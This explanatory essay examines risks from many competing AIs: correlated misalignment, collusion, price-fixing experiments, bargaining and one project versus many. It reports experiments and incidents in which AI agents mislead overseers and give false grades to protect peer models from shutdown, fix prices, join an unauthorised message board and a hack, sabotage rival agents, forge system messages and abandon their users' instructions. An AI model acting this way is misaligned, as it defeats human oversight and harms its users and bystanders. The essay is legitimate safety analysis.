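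But the balance Millidge describes is between AIs, and people might have as little say in it as peasants had in the wars of European kings. Millidge suggests the AIs might end a stalemate by dividing resources according to their relative power. People would get little from such a deal unless at least one powerful AI cared about them.

### Whether AIs would be misaligned together

The thought experiment works best if each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. With ten independent AIs, each with a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If all ten are either aligned or misaligned together, because they were trained by the same method, the chance is only 10%, the same as with a single AI. If the ten run on three independently trained models, it is 27%.

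Rival AIs are likely to have the same or similar faults, because developers read the same research and train their models in similar ways. If a popular method trains models to please their human judges rather than be honest with them, it will probably do so at every company that uses it. Many companies adapt a copy of someone else's model instead of training their own. Others use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, and this may pass on the stronger model's faults along with its skills.

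Copies of one model can behave very much alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their version of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at once. Agents in real use would have more varied instructions and histories, so they would probably behave less alike.

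Models from different developers vary more. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested how five developers' models treat other AIs. When a subordinate AI received abusive comments on its work, Claude Opus 4.8 comforted it more often than any other model, and Grok 4.3 almost never did. Training can evidently produce different dispositions, but a difference in how models treat other AIs doesn't show that they would differ over whether to act against people.

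Whether a shared fate is worse for people depends on how many aligned AIs they need. The table assumes ten AIs, each with a 10% chance of being aligned.

| Aligned AIs needed | Chance if independent | Chance if all share one fate |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 65% | 10% |
| At least 2 | 26% | 10% |
| At least 3 | 7% | 10% |
| At least 5 | 0.2% | 10% |

If people need three or more AI allies, they are better off when the AIs are either all aligned or all misaligned than when each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. The result changes if alignment usually works. If each AI has a 90% chance of being aligned and people need five allies, independence raises the chance of having enough from 90% to over 99.9%. Variety therefore helps developers who are already fairly good at alignment, but it can't make up for being bad at it.

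### Whether one aligned AI would be enough

Millidge expects AIs to be able to contain a rogue AI, much as societies contain criminals, if enough of them are aligned and defence is at least as easy as attack. If defence is much easier, one aligned AI in ten might be enough. But if attack is much easier, a single misaligned AI could do immense damage whatever the others did.

If one misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe that the others couldn't stop, having more AIs increases the risk. If each AI independently has a 10% chance of being misaligned, the chance that at least one of ten is misaligned is about 65%. Nuclear command is the extreme example. If the AI in charge of one country's arsenal launched its missiles, eight aligned AIs in charge of the other arsenals couldn't call them back.

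An aligned AI might also have to persuade others that it was right. Suppose one of a government's ten AI advisers warns that the other nine are planning a coup, and the nine reply that it is malfunctioning. Anthropic studied a milder version by giving groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. With most models, the group chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of cases, although a single agent with all the facts almost always did. Groups running Mythos 5, a stronger model, were right about 85% of the time. No agent was trying to mislead the others, so a lone honest AI among conspirators could find it harder to persuade anyone.

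Even a successful protector might not last. Millidge worries that competition would favour AIs that spend nothing on people. Suppose misaligned AIs double their resources every year, while an aligned AI spends enough on people that its resources grow by only 90% a year. If it starts with the same resources as each rival, it will have about 60% as much as a rival after ten years and 36% after twenty. It would then need allies, or laws that limited its rivals' growth.

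### What collusion requires

AIs that people rely on to watch one another might cooperate against humans. To do so, they would have to communicate or predict one another's behavior, and prediction should be easiest for copies of the same model. Their goals would also have to be compatible. Two AIs that each seek all the world's computing power have little to offer each other, but one that seeks computing power and one that seeks land could make a deal. Finally, each AI would need some assurance that the other will keep its promise, since no court would enforce their agreement.

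AIs may find it easier than human conspirators do to assure one another that they will cooperate. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes AIs that commit to a procedure for making decisions and let one another verify it. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a forum post, mentions work by Andrew Critch and others on programs that can read one another's code before deciding whether to cooperate. The post expresses hope that such programs would help people and states make agreements, but the same ability would help AIs conspire. Nobody can yet read a large neural network's intentions in this way, so for now an AI would have to judge another mostly by its behaviour.

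### Experiments on price-fixing

Price-fixing is a convenient form of collusion to study because its effect is measurable. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues claim to have been the first to test whether language-model agents would keep prices high without being told to collude. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues in which such agents divided markets among themselves without communicating directly.

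The theory behind these experiments is simple. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a month if both charge a high price and 6 if both compete. A seller that undercuts the other earns 14 for one month, after which both compete for good. It gains 4 once and loses 4 in every later month. If δ is what it thinks a dollar next month is worth today, it will keep the price high when

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 14 + 6δ/(1 − δ),

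which is true when δ is at least 0.5. Collusion therefore needs sellers that are patient, and that can tell when a rival has cut its price.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested this with agents running on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. In each round, the agents set prices and learned their own sales and profit, but never saw the formula that determined demand. The researchers made some agents short-sighted by telling them to maximise profit over a shorter period.

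| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one running on a larger model | 21% |
| One patient agent and one simpler learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

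Differences in the agents' goals or information weakened collusion, but a difference in model size had little effect. The larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. If this carries over to oversight, a company couldn't rule out collusion just by having a weaker AI monitor a stronger one.

But five sellers may not be enough to prevent collusion. Anthropic ran a similar game with three to eight agents. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't exchange messages, they still matched one another's prices to the penny using a public list. Anthropic doesn't report how often this happened or how it varied with the number of agents.

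These experiments show that AIs can coordinate without talking, but not that they would do so against their principals. The agents were told to earn profits, and high prices did that, so their owners might have been pleased with the result. Instructions can also help. Agents running on GPT-5-mini responded when Keppo and colleagues told them to avoid collusion.

### Models that protect other models

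Other experiments come closer to testing whether one AI would report or switch off another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) tested eight models on tasks that, if done properly, would harm or shut down another AI. Toback's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026) describes one scenario, in which a fictional company told Gemini 3 Pro to take a server out of service. Nobody told the models to protect the other AI. They learned only that it existed and how it had behaved towards them.

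All eight models tested sometimes protected another AI from being shut down, by misleading the people in charge or interfering with the shutdown. They did this more often for an AI that had been cooperative, in up to 99% of runs, but also for some they recognised as uncooperative. Some models assigned to grade the other AI gave it false marks, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026).

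The 99% is the highest rate in any set-up, not a typical one, and the companies and shutdowns were fictional. It is unclear why the models did it. A model might consider deleting a useful system a mistake, or it might be acting out a familiar kind of story. The motive makes little difference to someone who relies on an AI as a monitor, because false marks hide a dangerous AI whether they are given out of kindness or as part of a plot.

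Cassel and colleagues looked for such kindness in more ordinary work. They tested models in seven settings, such as managing another AI, sharing a queue for computing time with it or designing an experiment on it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated models from their own family better than other models, while Grok 4.3 treated other copies of Grok worse. Averaged over all settings, the difference in treatment was at most 13 percentage points. The researchers saw no model secretly sabotage an experiment to protect its subject, and they stress that nobody has established a link between this kind of concern and collusion in current models.

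Models from different developers also tried to trick each other. When a Kimi K3 agent wouldn't give up its places in the queue, a Gemini agent sent it a fake system message telling it to cancel jobs. The agents that received such messages usually recognized that they were fake. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes rival AIs will check one another. A company that wants an AI to monitor Claude should probably choose one from another model family.

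Agents have also cooperated against the rules outside a fictional setting. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, about 1,200 agents running several of OpenAI's models communicated through an unauthorised message board during an OpenAI experiment in July 2026, and about 700 took part in hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cassel and colleagues report that METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents joined in because they were generally inclined to help their peers. The agents all came from one developer, so the incident is weaker evidence about AIs from rival companies.

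### How a fight between AIs could harm bystanders

AIs that don't collude might fight, and people could be hurt even if neither side intended it. Suppose two AIs are fighting over a data centre, and one cuts off its electricity to disable the other. If the same power line supplies a hospital, patients may die. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humanity as a whole could become a "civilian casualty" in this way. The danger is greater if people have put AIs in charge of things both sides need, such as power and communications.

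Anthropic set up a small conflict of this kind by giving agents incompatible tasks, without telling any of them to fight. Three copies of the same Claude model had to rewrite one running program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another's work and lock one another out. One agent noted in its reasoning that an endless fight would make the service unusable. That would have harmed its users, whom no agent was trying to attack.

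Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. But the stronger models often locked the others out before making peace. They could restore access on a shared test machine, but in a fight over a power grid, the blackout would already have happened. A manager could also have settled the dispute in a minute by choosing which language to use, but if two states' AIs were fighting, there might be nobody with the authority to settle it.

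### What would make AIs bargain instead

War wastes resources, so two AIs can usually find a division that both prefer to fighting, as people and an AI can in Goldstein's bargaining model. DiGiovanni explains how they might still fail to agree. Each AI can commit to a minimum share before they negotiate. If one has committed to taking at least 50% of some resource and the other to at least 70%, no division satisfies both. Each then does whatever it said it would do if talks failed, which could mean going to war.

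An AI might avoid learning what its rival has committed to, so that the rival gains nothing by committing first. If both do this, they may commit to incompatible demands without knowing it.

Conditional commitments could prevent some of these failures. For example, an AI might commit to demanding 70%, but also to renegotiating if its rival's demand turned out to be incompatible and the rival had made the same promise. Each would need to verify the other's promise, perhaps with tools for inspecting models or through a third party that both trusted. This would be harder for real AIs than in DiGiovanni's model, where there are only two AIs, all their commitments are credible and neither has private information.

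AIs could also settle their conflicts in ways that harm people's interests. In several of Anthropic's runs, the Mythos 5 agents sensibly ended their conflict by agreeing among themselves to hold a contest for the fastest program. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

An aligned AI might be at a disadvantage in such bargaining because it cares about bystanders. Suppose two AIs dispute a data centre worth $5 billion, and a fight would cost each of them $1 billion and the public $100 billion. An AI that ignores the public's losses will prefer a fight to an equal split if it thinks it has more than a 70% chance of winning. An aligned AI counts the public's losses, so it would rather give up the whole data centre than fight. If its rival knows this, the rival can demand everything. The aligned AI could resist by committing in advance never to give in to such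 threats, but that would risk the fight it wants to avoid.

### One controlled project or many competing ones

People who want a single, tightly controlled project to develop the most powerful AI argue that such AI is too dangerous to have in many hands. The forum post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* makes this argument even about superintelligent AIs that obey their owners. It concludes that humanity could survive having more than one only if there were very few, such as a handful controlled by a few governments.

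A project without competitors could also take its time. Suppose one careful project has a 50% chance of producing an aligned AI, while each of ten hurried competitors has a 10% chance. The competitors do better only if one aligned AI is enough and their results are nearly independent. With full independence, their chance of success is 65%. It falls to 26% if two aligned AIs are needed, and to 10% if all ten projects succeed or fail together. The 50% is invented, but the example shows how much extra care could help.

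Getting to a single project is difficult. A country that tries to do it by winning a race won't have time to be careful. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma between two states. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as the best people at every kind of thinking. Each state gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so each does better by racing whatever the other does.

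Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this leaves out much of the danger to the winner. An AI developed in a hurry might turn on the state that built it, and a rival that expected to be dominated might start a war first. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. If these considerations reduced the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2, each state would prefer to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same. Cooperation would then be possible but not easy, because each state would still want to race if it expected the other to.

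States might instead create a single project by treaty. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that such a project would still be a single point of failure. Ruthless people would compete to run it, spies and attackers would target it, and fewer independent teams would test its AI for deception. If it produced a misaligned AI, there might be no other AI strong enough to help.

Supporters of having many AI projects can reply that competition keeps any one mistake from being final. Millidge points out that someone who expects a single dominant AI to be bad has a reason to race even with no hope of winning, because a close second leaves the winner less time to take over. But a close race pushes every developer to cut corners, which makes each AI less likely to be aligned. The defences that stop a misaligned AI from eliminating its rivals would also stop an aligned AI from disarming misaligned ones,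 so people might have to live with misaligned AIs indefinitely.

Governments could also allow a few projects under common safety rules. The differences between the projects would then matter more than their number. Ten companies that adapt the same model would provide little check on one another. Three that train their own models, and let outsiders monitor them with a fourth company's AI, might provide a substantial one. Requiring every developer to use the same training method would remove much of that benefit, so rules that specify which tests a model must pass would usually be better.

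An exception would be a method that clearly worked. Suppose it raised each AI's chance of being aligned from 10% to 60%, but meant that all ten would succeed or fail together. If one aligned AI were enough to protect everyone, the chance of having it would fall slightly, from 65% to 60%. If it took three, the chance of having them would rise from 7% to 60%. Unless governments were confident that one would be enough, they should want every developer to use the method.
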